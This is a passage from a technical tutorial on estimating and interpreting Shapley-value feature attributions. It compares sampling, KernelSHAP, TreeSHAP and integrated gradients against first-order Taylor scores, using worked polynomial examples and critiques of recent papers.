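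Sampling can take more computation than the exact method for small games. The desk adds 2 in a third of all orders and nothing in the rest, so $s = 0.94$. A standard error of 0.01 would take about 8,900 sampled permutations, while the exact method needs the values of only eight coalitions.

The credits within a single pass sum to $f(x) - f(b)$ whatever the order. Permutation sampling against a fixed baseline therefore satisfies completeness after one pass, when the individual scores may still be far off. We therefore cannot use completeness to check whether the sampler has run long enough.

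Following each sampled order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. Each pass gives an interaction between two features entirely to whichever comes second, so averaging the two passes splits it equally, with no sampling error. The gain is smaller for the desk, whose interaction involves three features. The standard error from two passes falls from 0.67 with independent orders to 0.47 with an order and its reverse.

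### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee proposed KernelSHAP, which estimates all the scores together by regression. It approximates the value of each coalition by the sum of its members' scores, and chooses the scores that minimise

$$\sum_{S \neq \emptyset, N} \pi(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

The kernel $\pi(S)$ is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must be exact at both. The constant term must therefore equal the output with all features missing, and the scores must sum to $v(N)$. When the fit includes all coalitions, the scores that minimize its error are exactly the Shapley values.

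We can check this on the study room. With three features, $\pi$ is 1/3 for all six remaining coalitions, so the weights don't affect the answer. Let the desk and the lamp each score $y$. The three scores must add up to 5, so the book scores $5 - 2y$. The six squared errors add up to $12y^2 - 16y + 12$, which is smallest at $y = 2/3$, as before.

For larger $n$, KernelSHAP samples coalitions, evaluates the model on them and solves the regression on that sample. Each evaluation helps determine every feature's score, whereas permutation sampling uses each one in at most two marginal contributions. Lundberg and Lee reported that KernelSHAP needed fewer evaluations for similar accuracy. Sarpong and Commey say this advantage holds only for well-conditioned value functions.

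Most recent work changes which coalitions are drawn. Paired sampling evaluates each coalition together with its complement. It was long known to improve accuracy, but there was no good explanation why. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove in *PolySHAP* that it gives exactly the same estimates as fitting a model with an added term for every pair of features, then splitting each pair's coefficient equally between the two features. Pairwise interactions therefore no longer add error, much as when a permutation is used together with its reverse.

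They also fit higher-order terms directly, which improved accuracy in their experiments. The method needs more sampled coalitions than terms, which limits how high an order it can fit. With 50 features, there are 1,275 terms up to pairs and 20,875 up to triples.

Another change is to sample coalitions according to their leverage scores, which measure how much each observation can influence a regression. For KernelSHAP, this amounts to choosing a coalition size uniformly at random and then a random coalition of that size. As Fumagalli, Witter and Musco recount, the required number of coalitions then grows only slightly faster than the number of features. However, sampling that many coalitions only guarantees a weighted squared error close to the smallest that any additive fit can achieve. If the model has strong interactions, even the best additive fit is poor, so the guarantee allows larger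 errors in the scores.

Sampling coalitions without replacement avoids evaluating the same coalition twice. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) combines this method with variance estimates for the resulting scores. The variance falls to zero once the sample includes every coalition.

Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use a sampler based on the multilinear extension, which expresses the Shapley value as an integral. The sampler nominally uses five coalitions per feature. On a data set with 15 features, it took 15 seconds for LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, compared with 12 minutes for exact computation. For a neural network, it took about 4 minutes, compared with over 3 hours. With 121 features, it took 5 minutes for LightGBM and 28 minutes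 for the neural network.

Most of that computation comes from their value function. They define $v(S)$ as the performance of a model retrained on the features in $S$, so the scores describe how useful a feature is across a data set rather than its part in one prediction. They judge a ranking by how steeply performance falls when they remove the top features. On an income data set with LightGBM, their sampler scored 0.0732 by this measure and the exact Shapley value scored 0.0700. An estimate can't be more accurate than the exact value, so a better score on this measure is not evidence of a more accurate estimate.

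### Exact values for trees

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and others developed for tree ensembles, needs neither sampling nor enumeration. Its single-baseline version computes Shapley values for each leaf separately and adds them up. This works because Shapley values are linear and a tree's output is a sum over its leaves, where each leaf contributes its value $c$ if the input passes every test on the path to it and zero otherwise.

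Features whose tests both $x$ and $b$ pass have no effect on whether an input reaches the leaf. If both fail some feature's tests, no mixed input reaches the leaf, and it contributes nothing. Otherwise, let $a$ be the number of features whose tests only $x$ passes, and $k$ the number whose tests only $b$ passes. A coalition's mixed input reaches the leaf if the coalition contains all of the $a$ features and none of the $k$.

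One of the $a$ features earns $c$ if it joins after the other $a-1$ and before all of the $k$. One of the $k$ features loses $c$ if it joins after all of the $a$ and before the other $k-1$. Counting orders gives their scores:

$$c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,k!}{(a+k)!} \quad\text{and}\quad -c\,\frac{a!\,(k-1)!}{(a+k)!}.$$

Suppose a leaf has the value 12, and an applicant passes its income and savings tests but fails its debt test, while the baseline does the reverse. Income and savings get 2 each and debt gets −4. The total is zero because neither the applicant nor the baseline reaches the leaf.

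The most widely used version of TreeSHAP doesn't need a background set. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training examples that went that way. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees of depth 5 with 32 leaves each, that is about 800,000 elementary steps. Liu and colleagues timed TreeSHAP at 0.11 to 0.26 seconds on their three data sets, though without the retraining that their other methods required.

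"Exact" here means exact for the value function that the algorithm uses. Lundberg and his co-authors presented the branch-weighting version as computing conditional expectations. Van den Broeck and colleagues give a counterexample to this claim and prove that computing conditional values from a data set is #P-hard. A small repair therefore could not make the algorithm both exact and fast, unless every problem in #P can be solved quickly.

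The leaf-by-leaf argument also requires the output to be a sum, so it works for a boosted ensemble's log odds or a forest that averages probabilities, but not for a majority vote. The vote's final threshold makes each tree's effect depend on the other trees, which is why Marzouk and colleagues find such a gap between the two kinds of ensemble.

### Products and tensor networks

Some models multiply the effects of their features. The odds from a logistic regression are an example, since $e^{x_1+x_2} = e^{x_1}e^{x_2}$. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, exploit this structure. If feature $j$ multiplies the output by $u_j$ when present and by 1 when missing, then

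$$\phi_i = (u_i - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i}(1 - t + t\,u_j)\,dt.$$

The product is the expected value of a coalition that each other feature joins independently with probability $t$. Averaging over $t$ reproduces the Shapley weights. The integrand is a polynomial of degree at most $n-1$, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which replaces an integral with a weighted sum at well-chosen points, is exact with $n/2$ points, rounded up.

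For the earlier logistic model with logit $x_1 + x_2$, input $(3,1)$ and an all-zero baseline, QuadraSHAP needs only one point, $t = 1/2$, to compute the scores on the odds scale, which are 35.5 and 18.1. Their ratio is about 2 to 1, lower than on either the logit or the probability scale. QuadraSHAP needs little computation to explain the odds, but that alone doesn't make them the right output to explain.

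Mohammadi and colleagues applied the method to a Cox survival model that predicts relative risk over time from 396,065 features. Full quadrature used 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient on a graphics processor. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ per score, the method certified 41 to 53 points as sufficient and took 0.36 seconds. The largest observed difference from the full calculation was $1.75 \times 10^{-7}$.

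The certificate covers the error of the integral, not rounding or the choice of the 30 background patients. A Cox model's log risk is linear in the features, so an analyst willing to explain the log risk instead of the risk doesn't need the integral.

When a model has no such formula, one can fit a structured substitute to its coalition values. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) does this for models whose inputs are graphs, such as molecules with atoms as features. It approximates the table of all $2^n$ coalition values by a tensor network, a set of small arrays, one per atom, connected along the edges of the graph. The method trains the network on a sample of coalitions and then computes the network's Shapley values without calling the original model again.

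On molecules with up to 20 atoms, as few as 50 calls to the model gave scores whose cosine similarity with the exact values was above 0.99. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of scores, treated as vectors. Even at 0.99, the error vector can be 14% as long as the vector of exact values, so small scores may be badly wrong.

Heidari and Rabusseau also prove that if the substitute is within $\varepsilon$ of the model on every coalition, each score is within $2\varepsilon$ of the model's, because a marginal contribution is a difference of two values. They can check the fit only on a sample of coalitions. The method also assumes that distant atoms interact mainly through the atoms between them, and training takes time. In one comparison, a single explanation took 198 seconds, compared with 12 for GraphSHAP-IQ, an exact method for graph networks. The substitute became faster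 on average after between 20 and 50 repeated queries of the same molecule. It is most useful when each call to the model takes a lot of computation.

### Telling estimation error from a real difference

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that denies a loan with high confidence. One run of SHAP gives the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons. A second run on the same model and applicant gives savings, checking account status and credit history.

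They reran KernelSHAP with five different samples of 100 background examples and up to 1,024 coalitions. Three of their four data sets have 8 to 10 features, so that limit covers every coalition. Differences between runs on those data sets must come from the background sample, and drawing more coalitions would not reduce them. The credit data has 16 features and 65,536 coalitions, so both sources of error can matter there. Raising the limit takes more computing time, and explaining 9,000 cases once took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

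The disagreement was much clearer in the rankings than in the distance between lists of scores. Some ranking differences are harmless. If two features have true scores of 0.30 and 0.29, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.01 each, their order will be wrong in about a quarter of runs. But a complete change in the top three features matters when a lender has to tell an applicant why it refused the loan.

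Agreement between runs doesn't prove accuracy either. When Hwang and colleagues summarised the background data by cluster centres, the runs agreed better with one another, but the scores could be far from those based on the full training set because the summary had changed the value function.

A comparison between a Shapley estimate and a gradient-based score should therefore use the same background set for both and repeat only the coalition sampling. Retraining the model between runs would add a third source of variation. The spread across runs gives a standard error for each Shapley estimate, and a gap of several standard errors points to a real difference between the methods. With 100 features, about five will differ by more than two standard errors by chance, so a threshold near 3.5 standard errors is safer.

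Sampling more permutations is another way to check whether a gap between the two scores comes from sampling error. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, four times as many permutations halve the scatter of the estimates around 1/2, but the gap between 1/2 and the gradient × input score of 1 stays the same.

Sampling noise also limits the measured agreement between Shapley values and any other method. If two independent Shapley runs correlate at 0.8, the exact Shapley values would correlate with either run at only about 0.89, the square root of 0.8. A gradient score that correlates at 0.85 with one run may therefore agree much more closely with the exact values.

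## First-order Taylor scores compared with Shapley values, term by term

However many permutations one samples, the Shapley value of a product and its gradient × input score stay apart. The gap comes from particular terms in the model's Taylor expansion, and a small polynomial is enough to find them:

$$f = 3x_1 + 2x_1x_2 + x_1^2x_2$$

Let $x = (1,2)$ and let the baseline be all zeros. The three terms equal 3, 4 and 2, so the total to explain is 9. The output is 3 with feature 1 alone and 0 with feature 2 alone. Feature 1 therefore adds 3 if it joins first and 9 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. Feature 2 adds 0 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 3.

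### Choosing the expansion point

Subtracting the sum of the first-order Taylor scores from the total to explain gives the remainder, which depends on the expansion point.

The gradient of the polynomial is $(3 + 2x_2 + 2x_1x_2,\; 2x_1 + x_1^2)$. The table gives the scores and the remainder for four expansion points.

| Expansion point | Gradient | Change | Scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
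| Baseline, (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 2) | (3, 0) | 6 |
| Input, (1, 2) | (11, 3) | (1, 2) | (11, 6) | −8 |
| Midpoint, (1/2, 1) | (6, 1.25) | (1, 2) | (6, 2.5) | 0.5 |
| Nearest root, (0, 2) | (7, 0) | (1, 0) | (7, 0) | 2 |

The remainder takes almost no extra computation, and if it is large, the first-order scores are not Shapley values. Shapley values sum to the total, so their differences from the first-order scores must sum to the remainder. With a remainder of $r$ and $n$ features, at least one score differs from its Shapley value by $|r|/n$ or more.

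A remainder of zero does not guarantee that the Taylor scores equal the Shapley values. By the mean value theorem, there is always a point on the straight line from $b$ to $x$ where the remainder is zero. In this example it lies about 54% of the way along, and the scores there are $(6.29, 2.71)$, which sum to 9 but differ from the Shapley values $(6, 3)$.

Expanding at a root point also changes the baseline to that root. The polynomial is zero whenever $x_1 = 0$, so the root nearest to $x$ is $(0,2)$. Feature 2 has the same value there as in $x$, so its score is zero. The fair comparison for the Taylor scores $(7,0)$ is with the Shapley values for the baseline $(0,2)$, which are $(9,0)$. Comparing $(7,0)$ with $(6,3)$ would mix the effect of the new baseline with the effect of dropping higher-order terms.

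For a large network there is usually no formula for a root, and Samek and colleagues describe two problems with searching for one. The search can end at an adversarial example, an input that looks the same as $x$ to a person but gives a completely different model output. The scores then describe $x - a$, a pattern of tiny pixel differences. The gradient can also be erratic. In consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of an image classifier's "barbell" score changed much faster than the score did. An explanation that uses the gradient at a single point can therefore differ between two frames with almost the same score.

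### How each method divides a Taylor term

Suppose that $f$ equals its infinite Taylor expansion around $b$. Putting the derivatives and factorials into one coefficient $c_\kappa$ per term gives

$$f(x) - f(b) = \sum_\kappa c_\kappa\, d_1^{\kappa_1} d_2^{\kappa_2} \cdots d_n^{\kappa_n}.$$

The list $\kappa$ contains the exponents, $|\kappa|$ is their sum, and $S$ is the set of features with an exponent of at least 1. The term $x_1^2x_2$ has $\kappa = (2,1)$, $|\kappa| = 3$ and $S = \{1,2\}$.

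The link to Shapley values is that all the terms on a set $S$ add up to the interaction dividend $I(S)$. To prove this, let $J(S)$ be the sum of the terms on $S$. The value of a coalition $T$ comes from setting $d_i = 0$ for every feature outside $T$. A term on $S$ keeps its full value if $T$ contains all of $S$, and vanishes otherwise. Therefore

$$v(T) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subseteq T} J(S), \qquad\text{or}\qquad J(T) = v(T) - \sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subsetneq T} J(S).$$

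The second equation is the recursion that defines the dividends, so $J(S) = I(S)$ for every $S$. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* proves the same result for sets of two or more features. In the example, the dividends are 3 for feature 1, 0 for feature 2, and 4 + 2 = 6 for the pair.

The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of $S$, so each member gets $1/|S|$ of every term on $S$. The exponents make no difference. The shares for the other methods follow from what each does to a single term:

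- **Gradient at $x$.** Differentiating the term with respect to $x_i$ lowers the exponent of $d_i$ by one and multiplies the term by $\kappa_i$. Multiplying by $d_i$ restores the exponent, so the share is $\kappa_i$.
- **Gradient at $b$.** Every $d_j$ is zero there, so the derivative vanishes unless the term is linear. The share is 1 for a linear term and 0 for any other.
- **Gradient at the midpoint.** After differentiation, $|\kappa| - 1$ factors remain, each at half its full size. The share is $\kappa_i / 2^{|\kappa|-1}$.
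- **Leave-one-out occlusion.** This method resets one feature to its baseline value and records how far the output falls. All terms containing that feature disappear, so the share is 1.

Integrated gradients, by comparison, gives feature $i$ the share $\kappa_i/|\kappa|$.

| Method | Feature $i$'s share of a term on $S$ | Sum of all shares |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $1/\lvert S\rvert$ | 1 |
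| Gradient at $b$, times $d$ | 1 if the term is linear, otherwise 0 | 1 or 0 |
| Gradient at $x$, times $d$ | $\kappa_i$ | $\lvert\kappa\rvert$ |
| Gradient at the midpoint, times $d$ | $\kappa_i/2^{\lvert\kappa\rvert-1}$ | $\lvert\kappa\rvert/2^{\lvert\kappa\rvert-1}$ |
| Leave-one-out occlusion | 1 | $\lvert S\rvert$ |

Applied to the polynomial, the shares account for every number in the comparison:

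| Method | From $3x_1$ (worth 3) | From $2x_1x_2$ (worth 4) | From $x_1^2x_2$ (worth 2) | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | (3, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (6, 3) | 9 |
| Gradient at $b$, times $d$ | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Gradient at $x$, times $d$ | (3, 0) | (4, 4) | (4, 2) | (11, 6) | 17 |
| Midpoint gradient, times $d$ | (3, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, 0.5) | (6, 2.5) | 8.5 |
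| Leave-one-out occlusion | (3, 0) | (4, 4) | (2, 2) | (9, 6) | 15 |

All five methods treat the linear term the same way. The gradient at $x$ counts $x_1^2x_2$ three times, twice for feature 1 and once for feature 2, while occlusion counts it twice.

The dividends exist for any value function, but the Taylor series can be divided up this way only if it converges to $f$. Convergence can fail even for a smooth model. In the earlier logistic model with logit $x_1 + x_2$ and an all-zero baseline, the input $(3,1)$ gives a logit of 4, but the series for the probability converges only for logits between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The terms that involve both features have no finite sum, although the pair's dividend, computed from the coalition values, is −0.20. Networks with kinks, such as ReLU networks, have no such expansion across a kink.

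### Expanding at the input instead

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* describes gradient × input as a single first-order term and concludes that the method ignores all higher-order terms. This seems to contradict the share of $\kappa_i$ derived above because the paper defines its Taylor terms with derivatives at $b$ but takes the derivative at $x$ in its proof for gradient × input. If one expands at $b$ throughout, gradient × input includes something from every term.

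Expanding at the input $x$ is also legitimate. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) do this in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* to approximate the output at the baseline, so the change in each feature is $b_i - x_i$. They split the second-order terms into an independent part, from the diagonal of the matrix of second derivatives, and an interactive part, from the rest of the matrix.

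For the polynomial, the expansion at $x$ splits the same total of 9 quite differently:

$$f(x) - f(b) = \underbrace{11 - 2}_{\text{feature 1 alone}} + \underbrace{6}_{\text{feature 2 alone}} + \underbrace{(-8) + 2}_{\text{both together}}$$

| Expansion point | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| $x$ | 9 | 6 | −6 |

Even the sign of the interaction depends on whether we start at $b$ or $x$. Starting at $b$, adding both features increases the output by more than the sum of the increases from adding each alone. Starting at $x$, removing either feature eliminates most of the output, so the two separate losses sum to more than the loss from removing both.

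The Shapley values are the same from either end. Splitting the interaction equally gives 3 + 3 = 6 and 0 + 3 = 3 from one end, and 9 − 3 = 6 and 6 − 3 = 3 from the other. The values match for every model because removing features in some order produces the same marginal contributions as adding them in the reverse order, and the Shapley value averages over all orders.

The description of the other methods depends on the expansion point. Occlusion gives $(9, 6)$, which credits each feature with the whole interaction in the expansion at $b$, but with only its independent effect in the expansion at $x$. A claim that a method ignores or double-counts interactions is therefore incomplete without the expansion point.

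### When the scores agree

The table of shares also shows which models make two methods agree. Fix $b$, and suppose $f$ is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near $b$. If two methods give the same scores for every $x$ near $b$, the power series of those scores must have the same coefficients, so both methods must give every feature the same share of each term in $f$.

The gradient at $b$ gives the features in a nonlinear term no share of it, while the Shapley value always gives them a positive share, so the two agree only if $f$ has no nonlinear terms. The gradient at $x$ gives each feature $i$ in $S$ a share $\kappa_i \ge 1$, while the Shapley share is $1/|S| \le 1$. These are equal only if $S$ contains a single feature and its exponent is 1. Agreement at either end point therefore requires $f$ to be affine near $b$ (linear plus a constant).

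Occlusion matches the Shapley value only if $|S| = 1$ for every term. The model must then be additive, a sum of separate functions of one feature each:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

The midpoint gradient is more accurate than either end-point gradient. Its shares can match the Shapley shares only if they sum to 1, which requires $|\kappa| = 2^{|\kappa|-1}$. This holds only when $|\kappa|$ is 1 or 2. In both cases the individual shares match as well, since $d_i^2$ goes entirely to feature $i$ and $d_id_j$ is split equally between features $i$ and $j$. The midpoint gradient times $d$ therefore equals the Shapley value exactly when $f$ has no terms above second order.

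| Model near $b$ | Gradient at $b$ or at $x$ | Midpoint gradient | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | equal | equal | equal |
| Additive with squares, no higher powers | different | equal | equal |
| Additive with other curves | different | different | equal |
| Quadratic with interactions | different | equal | different |

A linear regression that includes squares and pairwise products of its features is a quadratic model. With 1,000 features, one gradient, taken at the midpoint between the input and a single baseline, gives all of its exact Shapley values against that baseline, whereas enumeration would take $2^{1000}$ evaluations. For interventional values, one computes a midpoint gradient for each background example and averages the resulting scores.

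Samek and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that three attribution methods agree on linear models without a constant, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Occlusion, a Taylor decomposition at the root point zero and the Shapley value all give feature $i$ the score $w_ix_i$. Adding a constant would not change these scores, but zero would no longer be a root and the scores would sum to $f(x) - f(0)$ instead of $f(x)$.

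They also tabulate which methods fit which framework. Occlusion, integrated gradients starting from zero, and the simplest LRP rule all match both the Shapley value and the Taylor decomposition for linear models. For nonlinear additive models, their table lists only occlusion, which matches the Shapley value but not the Taylor decomposition.

First-order Taylor scores can differ greatly from Shapley values even for additive models, which have no interactions to divide. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is $f_i(x_i) - f_i(b_i)$, the full change in its curve, whereas a first-order score multiplies the slope at one point by the whole distance. Suppose a model of crop yield includes the term $10(1 - e^{-x})$ for $x$ bags of fertiliser, and a field received 5 bags where the baseline is none. The Shapley value is 9.93. Using the gradient at the baseline gives 50, because the curve is steepest there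 and the score applies that slope to all 5 bags. Using the gradient at $x$ gives 0.34, because a further bag would hardly help, and using the gradient at the midpoint gives 4.10. The error comes from stopping at the first order, since keeping all of the single-feature terms in the Taylor expansion would give the Shapley value.

These conditions concern agreement at every input near the baseline. The methods can also agree at a single input without meeting the conditions, because the differences between their scores on separate terms can cancel. For $f = 3x_1x_2 - x_1^2x_2^2$ with an all-zero baseline, the output at $x = (1,1)$ is 2, and both the Shapley values and gradient × input are $(1,1)$. At $(1/2, 1/2)$, however, each Shapley value is 0.34 and each gradient × input score is 0.63. Testing only the first input could therefore give the false impression that the methods are interchangeable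 for this model.

### How quickly the gap shrinks near the baseline

Agreement improves as the input gets closer to the baseline. Let $g$ be the gradient at $b$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives there. The Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = g_i d_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_i \sum_j H_{ij} d_j + \text{terms of third order and above}.$$

The midpoint gradient reproduces both terms shown. The gradient at $b$ omits the second term, and the gradient at $x$ includes it without the factor of 1/2, so their errors are equal and opposite to leading order. Halving $d$ divides second-order terms by four and third-order terms by eight. The next table shows the larger of the two features' gaps from the Shapley value as the input to the polynomial is halved three times.

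| Input | Shapley value | Gap, gradient at $b$ | Gap, gradient at $x$ | Gap, midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (6, 3) | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| (1/2, 1) | (2.125, 0.625) | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.0625 |
| (1/4, 1/2) | (0.891, 0.141) | 0.141 | 0.172 | 0.0078 |
| (1/8, 1/4) | (0.408, 0.033) | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.0010 |

The end-point gaps shrink by a factor that approaches four, and the midpoint gap shrinks by exactly eight.

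The gap between a Taylor score and the Shapley value can shrink and still be a large fraction of the Shapley value. Feature 2 appears in the polynomial only together with feature 1, so its Shapley value also shrinks about fourfold with each halving. In every row, the gradient at $b$ gives feature 2 a score of zero. Its score from the gradient at $x$ is always exactly twice its Shapley value, because its exponent is always 1 and $S$ always has two members. Both end-point scores for feature 2 are therefore wrong by 100%, however close the input is to the baseline, while the midpoint score's relative error falls from 17% to 3%.

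*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* compares scores computed directly with scores rebuilt from first- and second-order Taylor terms, using models trained on images of handwritten digits. For a second-order polynomial, the rebuilt Shapley values had no error. For a three-layer network with smooth sigmoid units, the average error was 1.18% for the Shapley value and 2.46% for occlusion. These errors are small, but the baseline was the input plus random noise. The test confirms the algebra and suggests that second-order terms are enough when the baseline is close to the input. The higher-order terms could be much larger for a more distant baseline, such as a black image or an average customer.

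### What additive models reveal about Shapley values

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) approaches the same decomposition without derivatives. A generalised additive model is a sum of component functions, each of which uses only a few features. When each component uses one feature, one can read the model directly by plotting every component as a curve. Every function can be written in this form if components may use any number of features, but there are many ways to do so. For instance, $x_1x_2$ is a single component, but it also equals $(x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1) + x_1 + x_2 - 1$.

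As with functional ANOVA, choosing a value function selects one of these decompositions, with the interaction dividends as its components. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this for any value function where $v(S)$, without subtracting $v(\emptyset)$, depends only on the features in $S$ and equals $f(x)$ when all features are present. In the example, the first form of $x_1x_2$ corresponds to the baseline $(0,0)$ and the second to the baseline $(1,1)$. The amount of interaction in a model therefore depends partly on the baseline.

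Shapley values therefore recover a model that has no interactions. Each interventional value equals the feature's own component minus that component's average, even if the features are strongly dependent. Conditional values don't always have this property, as in the earlier example where an unused feature scored 0.4.

One way to look for interactions is to plot each example's Shapley value for a feature against the value of that feature. The points fall on one curve if the model is additive, and scatter vertically if other features modify the effect. Bordt and von Luxburg plotted age this way for a nearest-neighbour classifier of income, and the points scattered around an overall trend. They then reported interactions separately, and as they allowed more features in each interaction, the scatter in the remaining age effect shrank until the points lay on a curve.

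In an additive model, the gradient × input score for feature $i$ is $f_i'(x_i)\,d_i$, which depends only on that feature. The points in the same plot would therefore fall on a clean curve, and the plot would not show that the scores are wrong. For $f_i = x_i^2$ and a baseline of zero, the curve is twice as high as it should be.

Bordt and von Luxburg also point out that Shapley values are unrelated to the gradient, contrary to a common belief that they describe the model's behaviour near $x$. For example, suppose we add $k\,x_1(1 - x_1)$ to the polynomial. The new term is zero when $x_1$ is 0 or 1, so no coalition changes its value and the Shapley values remain $(6,3)$ for any $k$. The gradient at $x$ becomes $(11 - k, 6)$, which is $(6,6)$ if $k = 5$ and $(-89, 6)$ if $k = 100$. The two methods can therefore differ by any amount, even for a fixed input and baseline. This is compatible with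 the fourfold rule, which keeps the function fixed and moves the input towards the baseline.

### Other ways to divide an interaction

The comparison so far has treated the Shapley value as the standard. Another approach is to state what any reasonable division of the Taylor terms must satisfy, and then see which methods qualify. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* proposes three principles:

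- **Low approximation error.** The scores should account for nearly all of the Taylor expansion.
- **No unrelated allocation.** A term should go only to features that appear in it.
- **Complete allocation.** The shares of each term should sum to 1.

The Shapley value and integrated gradients satisfy all three. Occlusion fails the third, complete allocation, because it gives every member of an interaction the full amount. The paper says that gradient × input fails the first and satisfies the third, but this conclusion depends on taking the derivative at $x$. If all terms are defined at $b$, gradient × input includes every term but allocates it $|\kappa|$ times, so it fails complete allocation whenever $f$ has nonlinear terms.

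The paper reports that methods satisfying all three principles usually had lower infidelity on two small networks. Infidelity is the error in using the scores to predict how perturbing the input changes the output. Those methods were also slightly better on average at locating the main object in a photograph, although, as the paper notes, a network need not rely on the object that a person would outline. The principles do not determine how features share an interaction, so they would allow feature 1 to receive 99% of the interaction in $x_1x_2$.

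Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos (2025), in *TaylorPODA*, make deliberate use of this freedom. They propose three similar postulates. Precision gives each feature all of its own single-feature terms and no other feature's. Federation restricts an interaction to its members. Zero-discrepancy is completeness. To these they add a property called adaptation, which makes the shares of each interaction adjustable. Their score is

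$$a_i = I(\{i\}) + \sum_{S \ni i,\; |S| > 1} \xi_{i,S}\, I(S),$$

where the shares $\xi_{i,S}$ are positive and sum to 1 over the members of $S$. Setting every share to $1/|S|$ gives the Shapley value.

For the polynomial, with dividends of 3, 0 and 6, any scores between $(3,6)$ and $(9,0)$ satisfy the postulates, and either feature can have the higher score. The postulates do not require the Shapley symmetry axiom, so two features that are interchangeable in every coalition can receive different scores. Tang and colleagues regard equal shares as an arbitrary assumption, but it is less clear what should decide the shares instead.

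They choose the shares separately for each prediction by trying 16 random sets and keeping the best. To evaluate a set, they rank the features by absolute score, reveal them to the model one at a time from the top, and add up how far the expected output is from the actual prediction at each stage. A lower total is better. In tests with smooth neural networks on six data sets with up to nine features, using 100 test examples each, the method beat exact Shapley values on all six. For concrete strength the result was 0.221 against 0.274, and for cancer diagnosis 0.601 against 0.874. WeightedSHAP, an earlier method that tunes the weights on coalitions and gives up completeness, did even better on four of the six.

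This result is not surprising, because Tang and colleagues selected their scores by the same criterion they report, so they also include two other measures. For predicting the age of abalone, the error on one of these fell from 0.00062 to 0.00026, a clear improvement. On the three classification tasks, the differences from Shapley values were within the margin of error. All three measures depend only on the order of the features, so two sets of shares that produce the same ranking get the same result. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a feature deserves 50% or 80% of an interaction.

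The Taylor interpretation is also less exact in the experiments, because Tang and colleagues define a coalition's value as an expected output over the data instead of using a single baseline. The formula with dividends still works, but the dividends are generally not the terms of a Taylor expansion at any one point.

The number of coalitions needed to compute all the dividends grows exponentially with the number of features, so for images of 28 × 28 pixels the paper ignores interactions among more than a chosen number of features. It supports this with a housing model in which most dividends were smaller than 5% of the largest, but many small dividends can still have a large sum. The shortened formula starts from the occlusion score and subtracts the part of each interaction that belongs to other features. If it skips the subtraction for interactions among many features, each of those features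 keeps the whole amount, and the scores no longer satisfy zero-discrepancy. The paper's bound on the resulting error assumes that shrinking each dividend by its own factor can't increase the size of the sum. This can be false when the dividends have opposite signs. For example, 1 and −1 sum to 0, but 0.1 and −0.9 sum to −0.8.

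## Integrated gradients: where averaging the gradient gives the Shapley value

A gradient taken at a single point matches the Shapley value only for simple models, at best quadratic ones. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient over the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i = d_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(b + t\,d)\,dt.$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed this score for neural networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). As $t$ increases, $f$ changes at the rate $\sum_i d_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, so the integrals add up to $f(x) - f(b)$ and the score satisfies completeness.

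For the earlier polynomial $f = 3x_1 + 2x_1x_2 + x_1^2x_2$, with $x = (1,2)$ and an all-zero baseline, the gradient at $(t, 2t)$ is $(3 + 4t + 4t^2,\; 2t + t^2)$, which averages to $(6.33, 1.33)$. Multiplying by $d = (1,2)$ gives scores of $(6.33, 2.67)$. They sum to 9, as they should, but the Shapley values are $(6, 3)$.

In practice, one approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at $m$ points, which takes $m$ gradient evaluations regardless of the number of features. If the points are the midpoints of $m$ equal segments, the scores for the polynomial sum to $9 - 0.5/m^2$ instead of exactly 9, which gives 8.5 for one point and 8.995 for ten. Checking completeness is therefore more useful here than in permutation sampling, where the scores have the right sum after a single pass. The check can still miss errors in two features that cancel each other.

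### Where the formula comes from

Economists used the integrated gradients (IG) formula to share costs long before it was used in machine learning. Suppose two departments use $x_1$ and $x_2$ hours of a shared machine, at a total cost of $f(x_1,x_2)$. The Aumann–Shapley method charges each department, for every hour it uses, the average marginal cost of an extra hour of its use, where the average is taken as both departments' use is scaled up from zero in fixed proportion. IG with an all-zero baseline gives the same numbers.

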